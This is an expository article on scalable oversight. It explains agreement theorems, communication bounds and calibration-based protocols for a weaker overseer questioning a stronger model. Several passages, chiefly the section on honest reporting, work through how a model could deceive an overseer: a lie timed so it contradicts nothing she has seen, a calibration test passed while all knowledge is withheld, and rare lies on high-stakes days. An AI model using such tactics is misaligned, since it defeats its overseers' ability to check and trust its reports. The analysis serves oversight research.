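# Limits on how much a weaker overseer can learn through dialogue with a stronger model

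## What it means to learn from a better-informed party by talking

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people or weaker AI systems supervising them. In one family of methods, the weaker party (the overseer) questions the stronger system (the model) and then has to judge an answer or make a decision. How much the overseer can learn this way is partly a mathematical question, and most of the mathematics is older than today's language models. Economists have worked out when people with different evidence must come to agree. Computer scientists have calculated how many bits two parties need to exchange to compute something together, and have shown how a weak checker can detect lies from a more powerful party. Logicians have studied what two people can conclude from their combined beliefs by arguing.

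Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In their simple baseline, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant before answering, and did better than both the assistant alone and their own unaided performance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discuss supervising systems more intelligent than humans. Neither description specifies in what respect the system is stronger, what the overseer wants from the exchange, or why she should believe what she hears, and the theorems depend on all three.

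### The common setting

Nearly all the frameworks have the same basic setup. They start with a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. The overseer and the model observe different things about the true state, so each can rule out some states. The overseer cares about a quantity, given by a function f that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, it represents a yes-or-no question. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call the states, probabilities, private observations and quantity of interest together an "information structure".

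The two parties then talk by following a protocol, a set of rules that fixes who speaks when, which messages they may send and when the exchange ends. The transcript is the full sequence of messages. Razborov's essay *Communication Complexity* describes the version that goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in which every message is a string of zeros and ones. The first message depends only on what its sender has observed. The reply depends on that message and on what the replier has observed, and so on until one of them can work out the answer.

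In an example that fits almost every variant, a system has n components, and the model knows which are faulty. The overseer knows which components she will use and wants to know whether any of those are faulty. Neither party can answer alone. In symbols, the model holds a set F, the overseer holds a set U, and f is 1 if F and U share an element and 0 otherwise. This problem is called set disjointness, and Rao and Yehudayoff introduce it in the first two pages of their textbook *Communication Complexity*.

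With 1,000 components, the model could send the status of each, one bit apiece, and the overseer could compare the list with her plans. This proves an upper bound, meaning that some protocol solves the problem with n bits for n components. A lower bound is a proof that every protocol needs at least some number of bits. Both are usually given as orders of growth, which ignore constant factors. For large n, O(n) means "at most some constant times n", Ω(n) means "at least some constant times n", and Θ(n), or "of order n", means both. Razborov gives an example in which the number of bits needed does not grow at all. Two parties each hold a whole number and want to know whether the sum is a multiple of 2010. One sends the remainder of its number on division by 2010 and the other replies yes or no, which takes 12 bits however large the numbers are. It is not obvious whether the faulty-components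 question allows a comparable shortcut.

### What makes the model stronger

The model may know more than the overseer only because it has seen more. A mechanic who has opened a car's engine knows things about it that the owner doesn't, though the owner would understand each of them if told. The components example, as stated, has this kind of gap. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes some experiments with the same gap, in which AI debaters could read an article but the judge, another language model, could read only the passages they quoted.

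A gap in computing power can exist even when both parties have the same evidence. If two people have the same road map and the same list of forty towns, perhaps only the one with a computer will find a short round trip. The components example becomes a case of this sort if both parties hold the complete wiring diagram and the faults follow from it by a calculation too long for the overseer. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics and logic questions to study this kind of gap, with the judge and the debaters reading the same text. The standard mathematics of knowledge cannot represent such a gap, because its axioms imply that anyone who knows a proposition also knows whatever follows from it (*Common Knowledge*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). The overseer would therefore count as knowing the faults already. Theorems about limited computation need a framework that explicitly limits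 the steps a party can take.

The weaker party may also lack the concepts needed to understand a truthful answer. A piano tuner hears two strings "beating" against each other where a customer hears a note that is slightly off, and an answer about beating is of little use to the customer until she learns what it is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) labels the concepts a machine can use C_M and those a human can use C_H. Some concepts in C_M but outside C_H may become clear to a human with effort or a good explanation. The paper uses "alien concepts" only for those with no effective translation into human terms.

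At least some unfamiliar machine concepts can be taught, though how many there are is an open question. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had mastered the game by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters. These students were a favourable sample, since they were among the best chess players alive. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) cites the result as evidence that people will need new words to talk with such systems.

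Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case closer to oversight. A model learns to predict what cameras will show, and some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the overseer sees only the pictures. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced that work, the Alignment Research Center says the core difficulty is mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

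The theorems mostly do not cover this gap. In the usual setting, both parties have the full list of possible states and differ only in which ones they can rule out. A person who lacks a concept has a list with some states missing, and does not know that those states are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports a 1998 proof by Eddie Dekel and colleagues that standard models of knowledge cannot represent this kind of unawareness.

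Actual systems will probably be stronger than their overseers in several ways at once. Schut and colleagues attribute superhuman performance to raw computing power, to new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and to knowledge people lack. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that beat their AI judges on general benchmarks, gave them no privileged access to the answers, and recruited people without expertise in the topics as human judges. They wanted a broad measure of capability that included persuasiveness, and they concede that the measure is limited. Because it is so broad, a failure of the dialogue is hard to trace to one kind of gap.

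### Beliefs, expectations and common knowledge

A party starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it on evidence to get a posterior. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come out positive for people who have it than for people who don't. A positive test multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by ten, giving odds of 10 to 999, or a posterior probability of about 1%. A party that always updates this way is called a Bayesian.

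Two parties have a common prior if they start from the same probabilities over all states. Their opinions may still differ, but only because they have seen different evidence. This is a strong assumption. As Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement*, the parties must even start with the same probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence.

The expectation of f is its average over the states, weighted by each state's probability. For a yes-or-no question, the expectation is the probability of "yes".

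A small case shows how evidence and messages enter. Let there be a single component, faulty or working, which the overseer will use or leave alone. That makes four states, and each gets a probability of 25%. (Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, draws the same diagram for a person who is old or young, a man or a woman.) The model's observation sorts the states into two cells:

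- faulty and used, faulty and unused
- working and used, working and unused

A knowledge partition divides the possible states into cells. The model knows which cell of its partition contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. The overseer's partition groups the states differently, with the two "used" states in one cell and the two "unused" states in the other.

Let f be 1 if the component is both faulty and used, and 0 otherwise. Before any observations, the expectation of f is 1/4. Suppose the true state is "faulty and used". The model has observed only the fault and the overseer knows only that she plans to use the component, so each has an expectation of 1/2. If the model announces "faulty", the overseer's cell shrinks to a single state and her expectation rises to 1. The model's expectation stays at 1/2 because it has received no message. Messages in this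 setting split cells and never merge them, since neither party forgets.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows, so the fact is not yet common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud to the class.

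Partitions reduce the endless chain to a procedure that starts with the true state, adds every state the model would consider possible there, then adds every state the overseer would consider possible in any of those, and continues this way until the set stops growing. Whatever is true in every state of the final set is common knowledge. Before the model speaks, the set contains all four states, so the parties have no common knowledge about the component. After the announcement, it contains only the two "faulty" states, so the fault is common knowledge but the overseer's plan is not. Aumann's 1976 theorem, that Bayesians with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of differing estimates, uses common knowledge in this sense.

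### What the overseer may want from the exchange

Agreement is the easiest goal to define. Two parties agree within ε if their estimates differ by at most ε, though a theorem may allow a small probability δ that they differ by more. Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the one the parties would reach if they pooled everything they have observed. Frongillo and colleagues measure it by the average squared distance between the two estimates.

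An example from Neyman's thesis shows how agreement, accuracy and truth differ. A coin's chance of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal prior probability, and two people each see one flip. If both see heads, each estimates the chance of heads at 5/9, so they agree before talking. Their estimates are accurate, in the sense used here, if they match what the pooled evidence supports. That is 3/5 if they watched different flips and 5/9 if they watched the same one, so they were accurate from the start only in the second case. The coin's actual chance of heads is neither number, and two people who have both seen misleading evidence can be perfectly accurate in this sense and still be wrong about the world.

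Often the overseer only needs to make a good decision. Suppose she will go ahead with a project unless she thinks the probability of a fault exceeds 10%. An exchange that moves her estimate from 40% to 80% can make it much more accurate, but it doesn't change her decision, whereas a move from 9% to 11% stops the project. Whether a conversation is good enough therefore depends on her stakes as well as her estimates.

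Verifying a claim is different again, because the model supplies the answer and she only has to check it. If the model claims that component 17 is faulty and that she is about to use it, she can look at her plans and test the component without having to trust the model. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi's *The Story of Set Disjointness* describes the problem as the standard "hard-to-find but easy-to-recognize" case in the study of communication. However, checking is easy only when the model claims there is a fault, because no single test could confirm a claim that none of her components is faulty.

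### What the overseer may assume about the model

Much of the theory assumes that the model shares the overseer's aims, reports what it knows and follows the protocol. In his essay, Razborov explicitly assumes that the two parties trust each other completely and have nothing to hide.

If a model has aims of its own, an overseer who knows those aims can allow for them. Neyman gives an example from the economics of persuasion, in which a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses what to reveal to a judge who wants correct verdicts. The judge discounts what she hears but still learns something from it.

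The most cautious assumption is that the model may say anything. A guarantee must then hold for every possible sequence of messages, including those of a clever liar. Computer scientists traditionally call the parties Arthur and Merlin in this case. An experimental protocol that Kenton and colleagues use, called consultancy, comes close to this assumption. In it, a judge questions a single AI instructed to argue for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

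Guarantees that hold when the overseer can trust the model do not carry over to cases where the model may be lying. In the one-component example, a lying model announces "working". The overseer, who trusts the model, correctly applies Bayes' rule and lowers her probability of trouble from 1/2 to 0, then switches on a faulty part.

The main forms of dialogue combine these goals and assumptions as follows.

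| Form of dialogue | Overseer's goal | Assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging estimates | Agreement; accuracy only under further conditions | Shares her aims and reports honestly |
| Questions and answers in bits | The correct answer, or a good decision, at low cost | Shares her aims and follows the protocol |
| Exchanging arguments | The conclusions that the pooled beliefs support | Shares her aims and argues from what it believes |
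| Proof before a verifier | Verifying a claim | Will say anything |
| Rival arguments before a judge | Verifying a claim | Two models, each of which may say anything to win |
| Messages from an interested speaker | Deciding well | Has its own aims, which she knows |
| Rewarded answers | Accuracy | Has its own aim, the reward, which she sets |

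## Exchanging estimates until the parties agree

In the simplest form of dialogue, the overseer and the model each state their current expectation of f and revise it after hearing the other's, without giving reasons or showing evidence. The theory of such exchanges rests on *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The same holds for their expectations of any quantity f, and neither person needs to know the evidence behind the other's estimate.

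### Why the estimates must be equal

Let M be the final set in the procedure for finding common knowledge, to which neither party's uncertainty can add another state.

Suppose the model's estimate, p, is common knowledge. Then the model would give the estimate p in every state of M. M consists of whole cells of the model's partition, and the average of f over each of these cells is p, so the average over all of M is also p. M also consists of whole cells of the overseer's partition, so if her estimate, q, is common knowledge, the average over M is q by the same reasoning. The two parties share a prior, so M has only one average, and p = q. Under different priors, the two averages could differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives a proof along these lines for a finite set of states.

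Aumann published his theorem "with some diffidence", since it is trivial once the framework is in place. The theorem does not explain how two parties' estimates could become common knowledge. Stating each estimate once is usually not enough, because each party may change its estimate after hearing the other's.

### Announcing estimates in turn

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how parties can reach agreement by exchanging estimates. They take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on what it hears. If there are finitely many states, the parties agree after finitely many announcements, though not always on the estimate that their pooled evidence supports.

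Such a conversation can look odd, as a small example shows. Exactly one of nine valves has failed, and each is equally likely to have done so. The overseer plans to run a line that uses valves 1, 5 and 9, so f is 1 if the failed valve is one of these three and 0 otherwise. A sensor that only the model can read shows whether the failed valve is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. A gauge that only the overseer can read shows whether it is among 1–4, among 5–8, or valve 9. Both parties know how both instruments work. In fact, valve 1 has failed.

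| Message | Speaker | Estimate | Valves that the message publicly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 1/3 | None: each group of three contains one valve from her line |
| 2 | Overseer | 1/4 | 9: she would have said 1 |
| 3 | Model | 1/3 | 7 and 8: with 9 gone, it would have said 0 |
| 4 | Overseer | 1/4 | 5 and 6: with 7 and 8 gone, she would have said 1/2 |
| 5 | Model | 1/3 | 4: with 5 and 6 gone, it would have said 0 |
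| 6 | Overseer | 1/3 | None |

A listener would hear the two parties repeat their estimates until one party suddenly changes its estimate. Only message 5 gives either party new information about the valves, since the sensor had already narrowed the model's list to 1–3 and the gauge had narrowed the overseer's to 1–4. The earlier messages changed what each knew about the other's knowledge. Before the conversation, both parties knew that the overseer's estimate was 1/4, but this was not common knowledge. She thought valve 4 was possible. If it had been valve 4, the model would have thought valve 5 was possible, and so on up to valve 9, where her estimate would have been 1.

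Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is a case in which the parties disagree for n−1 steps, each repeating its own estimate, and then agree at step n. Polemarchakis later proved that any two finite sequences of estimates can arise in such a dialogue, provided they have the same length and end on the same number. A supervisor who reads only the estimates therefore cannot tell whether the parties reasoned well.

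### How many messages are enough

A finite conversation could still be impractically long. In work from 2004, published in 2005, Aaronson proved that two Bayesians with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will agree within ε, with probability at least 1−δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. He had started from nearly the opposite conjecture, that honest, rational people go on disagreeing because reaching agreement would take too long a conversation.

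The proof starts from an observation by the economist Robin Hanson. Once a party has announced an estimate, its own expectation of the listener's next estimate is the number it has just announced. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. One might think she should hope to drag him up to 10% or 15%. If the theorem's assumptions hold, she should expect him to move to 90%. He may land on 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she cannot predict on which side of her the next disagreement will fall. (More exactly, she can think a small rise likelier than a fall only if the fall would be correspondingly larger.)

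An overseer can apply the same rule to her own beliefs. If she can predict that a conversation will leave her more confident in the model's plan, then either her confidence is too low now or something other than evidence will raise it.

Suppose the model's estimate is 0.5, and the overseer's evidence will then move her to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average estimate stays at 0.5, but the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. The increase of 0.01 is the square of the distance she moved. In general, each message raises the expected square of the estimate by the expected squared gap between the speaker's estimate and the listener's new one. If that gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, the rise is more than δε². The square of an estimate between 0 and 1 is at most 1, so this can happen for fewer than 1/(δε²) messages.

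In the valve example, the square of the model's first estimate, averaged over all nine possible failures, is 0.111. After each successive message, the listener's average is 0.167, 0.185, 0.194 and then 0.204, where it stays once the parties agree.

The bound is 1,000 messages for agreement within 0.1 with probability 90%, and 64 messages for agreement within 0.25 with probability 75%. Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if an hour's conversation could bring any two people even that close to agreement on how much sea levels will rise.

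An estimate is a real number, so a single announcement could in principle carry a vast amount of information. Aaronson rules this out by limiting each message to two bits. His protocol uses an imaginary onlooker that shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of its own. Both parties can calculate the onlooker's estimate, so the speaker only has to say "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the onlooker's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²). The constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce, so for ε = δ = 0.1 the proof guarantees agreement within about three million messages.

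None of these bounds depends on how much the parties know. If each party holds n bits and they want to approximate a randomly chosen function of their combined bits to within 0.1, they must exchange on the order of n bits. Agreement requires less communication because the parties' estimates only have to be close to each other.

An overseer can also learn all she needs before the two parties agree. Suppose f is (2x + y)/3, where the model knows x, the overseer knows y, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Once the model reports x, the overseer knows f exactly. The model's estimate is still off by 1/6, so the two do not agree to within 0.1 until she replies.

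Aaronson's lower bound on the number of bits the parties must exchange under any protocol is small, of order log(1/ε). It comes from a case in which each party holds a large whole number and f is their sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To agree within ε, each party must send roughly the leading binary digits of its number, and halving ε adds about one digit. Aaronson left open whether there is a case in which every protocol needs a number of bits that grows like 1/ε or 1/ε².

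He found cases where the standard protocol of announcing estimates needs nearly 1/ε² messages. The model has one list of coin flips and the overseer has another, and f depends on products of neighbouring flips from the two lists. The model's first estimate reveals its first flip. The overseer can then compute a product she could not compute before, which moves her estimate by 2ε. Her reply reveals her own first flip, which does the same for the model, so each message creates a new disagreement as it resolves the last one.

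In the same cases, two messages are enough if the parties add noise. For δ = 1/2, each party sends about a dozen flips and is more likely to replace the later ones with random bits. The parties then agree within ε, however small ε is. They reach agreement faster because most of the flips stay secret.

These bounds cover only the time until the parties first come close to agreeing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, count a dialogue as finished only when neither party will change its mind again, because two parties can nearly agree for many steps and then disagree sharply. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies "lasting agreement", the point after which continuing the protocol could never change the action that either party reports as best. An overseer who ends the conversation at the first sign of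 agreement may miss a later message that would have changed her mind.

### Calculating what to say

A short conversation is little use if each message takes too long to compute. When each side has n bits of evidence, a perfect Bayesian has to average over a number of states that grows exponentially with n.

Aaronson therefore asked whether parties with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees their evidence and the transcript, could hardly tell the difference. He assumes that they can calculate f for any state and can draw random states that fit what either party might have observed. Before the conversation, the model samples states that fit its own evidence. For each of these, it samples states that the overseer would consider possible, then for each of those, states that the model would consider possible, and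 so on, to a depth equal to the number of messages. The overseer builds a similar tree. Each message lets them reweight the branches.

An estimate may lie so close to the boundary between two messages that the parties cannot determine by sampling which one to send. They therefore add a little random noise to every announcement to hide small errors. With this noise, they agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

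The number of calls the simulation makes to its two subroutines does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2, which means the parties' estimates come within 1/2 of each other half the time, the simulation makes more than 2^36,864 calls, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expected later work to reduce this number substantially, partly because real parties can probably sample states that fit the messages so far.

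He thought the most debatable assumption was that each party can sample from the other's possible observations. With an overseer and a stronger model, I expect this to fail first for the overseer. Whether or not it does, under this argument she can learn from the model's estimates only by imagining what it might have seen and what it would have concluded from each possibility.

### Whether the parties share a prior

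If neither the length of the conversation nor (in principle) the computation explains lasting disagreement, the cause may be that the parties lack a common prior. Suppose the overseer's prior probability of a fault is 10%, the model's is 50%, and neither has any evidence. If they know this about each other, they can repeat "10%" and "50%" forever without giving either one a reason to change its estimate.

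The result is worse if the overseer wrongly believes that the model shares her prior. She then infers from the model's 50% estimate that it has evidence nine times as likely with a fault as without one, and she raises her own estimate to 50%. They now agree, but only because she updated on evidence that the model does not have.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have defended common priors with an argument that Aaronson retells. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their schooling or their friends, and before that influence they had the same prior. The apparent difference in priors is therefore a difference in experience, which the theorem allows for. Taken to its limit, the argument leaves genes as the only source of different priors, and people then have to ask how far to trust an opinion they would have reversed with different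 genes. Hanson adds a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the priors that a person might have had. From that standpoint, it is hard to see why anyone should favour her own prior over someone else's.

Aaronson replies that the common-prior assumption is a poor guide to why people disagree. Five-year-olds at Sunday school, for example, are still forming their priors, rather than updating a shared prior over possible religions on what the teacher says. He accepts Aumann's point that an idealisation can be useful without being true, but objects to this one for two reasons. First, it requires an adult's beliefs to follow from the prior she had at two months old, as if she had been the same reasoner throughout. Second, it doesn't explain what the common prior is. Shared human genes cannot determine it, because a complete prior must cover even the chance of having the experiences of a five-legged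 alien, and the alien could argue in the same way that we should share its prior. Mathematics does not obviously determine it either. One proposal gives more probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could generate, but which program is shorter depends on the programming language.

On the pre-prior, he says that working out what one would expect under another person's prior is very different from adopting that expectation. He denies that there must be exactly one rational prior, but does not conclude that all priors are equally rational.

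The regress looks different between a person and an AI system. A model's starting probabilities come from its training data and training procedure, and an overseer's come from her genes and upbringing, so the two were never the same reasoner. Hanson's question still partly applies, because the overseer can ask whether that kind of training tends to produce good starting probabilities on questions like hers. If it does, she has reason to defer to them. But she would find that out by comparing the model's past estimates with what happened, and once she has that record, she may not need the common prior.

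Even a shared prior may be wrong. Aaronson computes the probability of agreement from the prior itself, so he guarantees only that both parties expect to agree when the conversation starts. If the prior gives almost no weight to the states that actually occur, it is hard to prove anything.

### Calibration in place of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with a track record. In its example, a doctor works with a predictive model that has learned from far more patients than she has treated but cannot observe things like how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two exchange estimates about a new case until their estimates are within ε of each other, and then they learn the true outcome, y.

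A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, the event happens in 70%. Conversation calibration asks for this separately for each thing the other party might just have said. For every round k and every pair of numbers v and v′, take the days on which the conversation reached round k, the overseer had just said v′, and the model answered v. The model is conversation-calibrated if, summed over those days,

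Σ (v − y) = 0.

The condition for the overseer is the same with the roles swapped. It depends only on the last two messages, so it is much easier to satisfy than a requirement of full Bayesian reasoning. In practice, the definition also groups nearby estimates together and allows for small errors. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it automatically.

Suppose that on some set of days the overseer estimates the chance of a fault at 0.3 and the model answers 0.7, and that a fault occurs on 70% of those days. The overseer's average squared error is 0.37 and the model's is 0.21. The improvement, 0.16, is the square of the 0.4 difference between their estimates, as in Aaronson's proof. So a round that leaves the two estimates differing by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of all days must reduce the average squared error by about δε². Because the error cannot fall below zero, the number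 of such rounds is limited.

After allowing for imperfect calibration, Collina and colleagues show that the parties agree to within ε on at least a fraction 1−δ of days after at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds, where a round is one message. This is 2,000 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1 and 250 for ε = δ = 0.2. These are upper bounds, and an actual conversation might take three rounds, but 250 messages about one case is more than most doctors would tolerate. The bound is lower if the parties exchange only the action each thinks best, and agreement means that each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. About 1/(εδ) rounds are then enough, or 25 for ε = δ = 0.2.

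The calibration requirement allows cases to arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks, and a simple algorithm can make any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever its partner is. The algorithm needs a record of outcomes, though, and the number of days needed grows like 1/(ε⁶δ³). Ignoring constants, that is about two million days for ε = δ = 0.2 and a billion for ε = δ = 0.1. A hospital network that sees many patients a day might reach the smaller figure. But an overseer asking whether a new kind of system is safe to deploy will have few comparable cases, and she may never learn the true answer for some of them.

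The guarantee also holds only for most days, so it may fail on any particular one. For two Bayesians with a correct common prior, Collina and colleagues can convert it into a guarantee about a single conversation, which recovers Aaronson's bound up to a constant. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, examines when calibrated agreement also pools what the parties know.

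### Updating correctly

The theorems need each party to draw the right conclusion from the other's number, and small distortions can do a lot of damage. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a case with three hidden coin flips, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1. The model sees the first and third, and the overseer sees the second. They must choose between two actions, and the probability that action 1 is right is

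0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the flips are +1, −1 and +1. The model cannot yet evaluate the terms that contain b₂, so it gives an estimate of 0.70. The overseer infers b₁ from this and answers 0.55. The model then infers b₂ and answers 0.45, and they correctly reject action 1. If they had exchanged only their preferred actions, both would have kept saying "action 1", because their preferences never reveal b₂. Exchanging only preferred actions leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

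Suppose the overseer defers slightly to the model. She understates her own confidence by a fifth and adds the whole of the model's lean towards action 1, so she says 0.74 instead of 0.55. Given the model's information, a proper answer would be either 0.55 or 0.85. The model therefore treats 0.74 as 0.85, the nearer value, and infers the wrong b₂. It then announces 0.95, which is near certainty in action 1, when the correct estimate of 0.45 slightly favours the other action.

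Data can correct this error. After the model gives an estimate of 0.70, such an overseer always answers 0.74 in one case and 0.98 in the other, so anyone with enough past outcomes can learn that her 0.74 should be read as 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that the method works for any distortion that keeps different estimates distinct once the other party's last statement is taken into account.

The researchers then tested this exchange of estimates on pairs of language models, using four OpenAI models from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini. Each partner saw half the cells of a small maze, and the last to speak chose the move. A pair solved the maze only if every move was right. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. When the researchers corrected the probabilities with a small network trained on 100 other mazes, the success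 rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

Part of this gain had little to do with subtle updating, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule. In a further comparison on two of the models, each partner received the other's full response, including its reasoning. This gave the models more to misread, and almost no pair solved a maze, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze by itself.

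### Reporting honestly

The valve example shows that the overseer can catch a false number only when it contradicts something she has observed, and a model that has her information can choose one that doesn't. Suppose the model is trying to get her to run the line. If it says "0" in message 3, she can tell it is lying, because an honest model would say that only if valve 7 or 8 had failed, and her gauge has ruled both out. If it waits until message 5 to say "0", she concludes that valve 4 has failed, drops her estimate to 0 and runs the line through the broken valve 1.

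Testing for conversation calibration requires no assumptions about the model's motives. A model that often skews its estimates will fail the test once the outcomes are known. But the test adds up errors across many days, so a rare lie on an important day barely changes the total. The test also can't detect lies on days whose outcomes nobody records.

A model can also pass the test while withholding everything it knows. It first states the long-run frequency of faults, then waits for the overseer's estimate and repeats it back to her. If her estimates are calibrated, the ones the model repeats are too. The two agree by the third message every day, but her estimate is exactly as good as if she had never asked.

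## Why agreement can leave the overseer uninformed

Two parties can agree completely and learn nothing from each other. Suppose an overseer and a model are trying to work out whether a machine is on. The overseer knows only whether the switch is up or down, and the model knows only whether up means on or off. All four combinations are equally likely.

The model doesn't know the position of the switch and the overseer doesn't know the wiring, so both say 1/2. Each would have said this whatever they had observed, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. Their shared estimate is common knowledge from the start, and repeating it would not help. If the model had told the overseer about the wiring, she would have known the answer at once.

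In the abstract version, each party holds one random bit and the question is whether the bits differ (a function called "exclusive or", or XOR). Neither bit alone helps answer the question, so both parties put the probability at 1/2 and agree. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a "false consensus". An overseer who relies on disagreement as a warning sign gets no warning here, although her average squared error is 1/4, the same as if she had observed nothing.

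### Substitutes and complements

Two pieces of evidence are informational substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. Neyman gives medical examples. If test B tends to give false positives for the same people as test A, a positive result on B adds little to a positive result on A, whereas tests for different subtypes of a disease can complement each other.

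Frongillo and colleagues measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it lowers the average squared error. The three cases compared below involve a yes-or-no question with even prior odds.

| Evidence | Worth of the first piece | Worth of the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| The same sensor reading, seen by both parties (80% reliable) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Readings from two separate sensors (each 80% reliable) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
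| The wiring and the switch position | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two rows are substitutes and the third is an extreme case of complements.

Evidence can also change from a substitute to a complement during a conversation. Suppose a risk score adds 0.6 if a warning light is on and 0.4 if the machine is on, and both parties can see the light. The model's evidence (the light and the wiring) is worth 0.09 to someone who knows nothing and 0.04 to the overseer, so at first it looks like a substitute for hers. Once both know that the light is on, the model has only the wiring to add, which is worth nothing without the switch position. Both parties then say 0.8, although the right answer is either 0.6 or 1.

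Frongillo and colleagues therefore require evidence to remain substitutable whatever the parties might have ruled out, a condition they call "rectangle substitutes". A rectangle is a set of observations the model may have made, paired with a set the overseer may have made. If the model's possible observations are the rows of a table and the overseer's are the columns, every transcript narrows the table to a rectangle.

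### When agreement implies accuracy

If the parties' information satisfies the rectangle substitutes condition, any protocol that brings them to agreement also makes them accurate. Frongillo and colleagues define disagreement as a quarter of the average squared difference between the two parties' estimates. If disagreement is at most ε, each party's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3).

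The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow slices. Because the parties nearly agree, the overseer can usually guess which slice contains the model's estimate, so hearing the slice would teach her little. Every observation that puts the model in that slice leads it to nearly the same estimate, so someone who knew only the slice would gain little from hearing the exact observation. The substitutes condition then implies that the overseer, who also has her own evidence, would gain no more than that person. She therefore loses little in total by not having the model's evidence. The substitutes condition fails in the switch example, where the wiring is worth nothing on its own but 1/4 to someone with the overseer's evidence.

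The cube root makes the guarantee weak in practice. Always answering 1/2 gives an average squared error of at most 1/4, and the bound improves on this only when the parties' estimates typically differ by less than 0.8 percentage points. The parties may do much better than the bound. If the substitutes condition fails by at most δ on average, the theorem still applies, but the bound rises by δ. When the condition holds, parties who agree also keep agreeing, to within a similar bound, so an overseer who stops early is less likely to miss a late reversal.

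Kong and Schoenebeck get a cleaner bound from a different condition. They call the parties' evidence substitutes if their observations are independent once the outcome is given, as when two sensors make their errors separately. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If n parties hold such evidence and, given everything said so far, no party's private evidence would add more than ε bits about the outcome, then the conversation is missing at most nε bits. With two parties and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 bits.

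The proof relies on such evidence providing at most as much information together as the sum of what each piece provides alone, because the sum counts any overlap twice. Talking preserves the independence, since each message depends only on the speaker's own evidence and the transcript, so the rule holds throughout the conversation. In the switch example, each party's evidence provides zero bits alone, but the two together provide one.

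This kind of independence also shortens the conversation. If the model's sensor indicates 4 to 1 odds of a fault and the overseer's separate sensor indicates the same, she can multiply the odds after a single message to get 16 to 1, or 94%.

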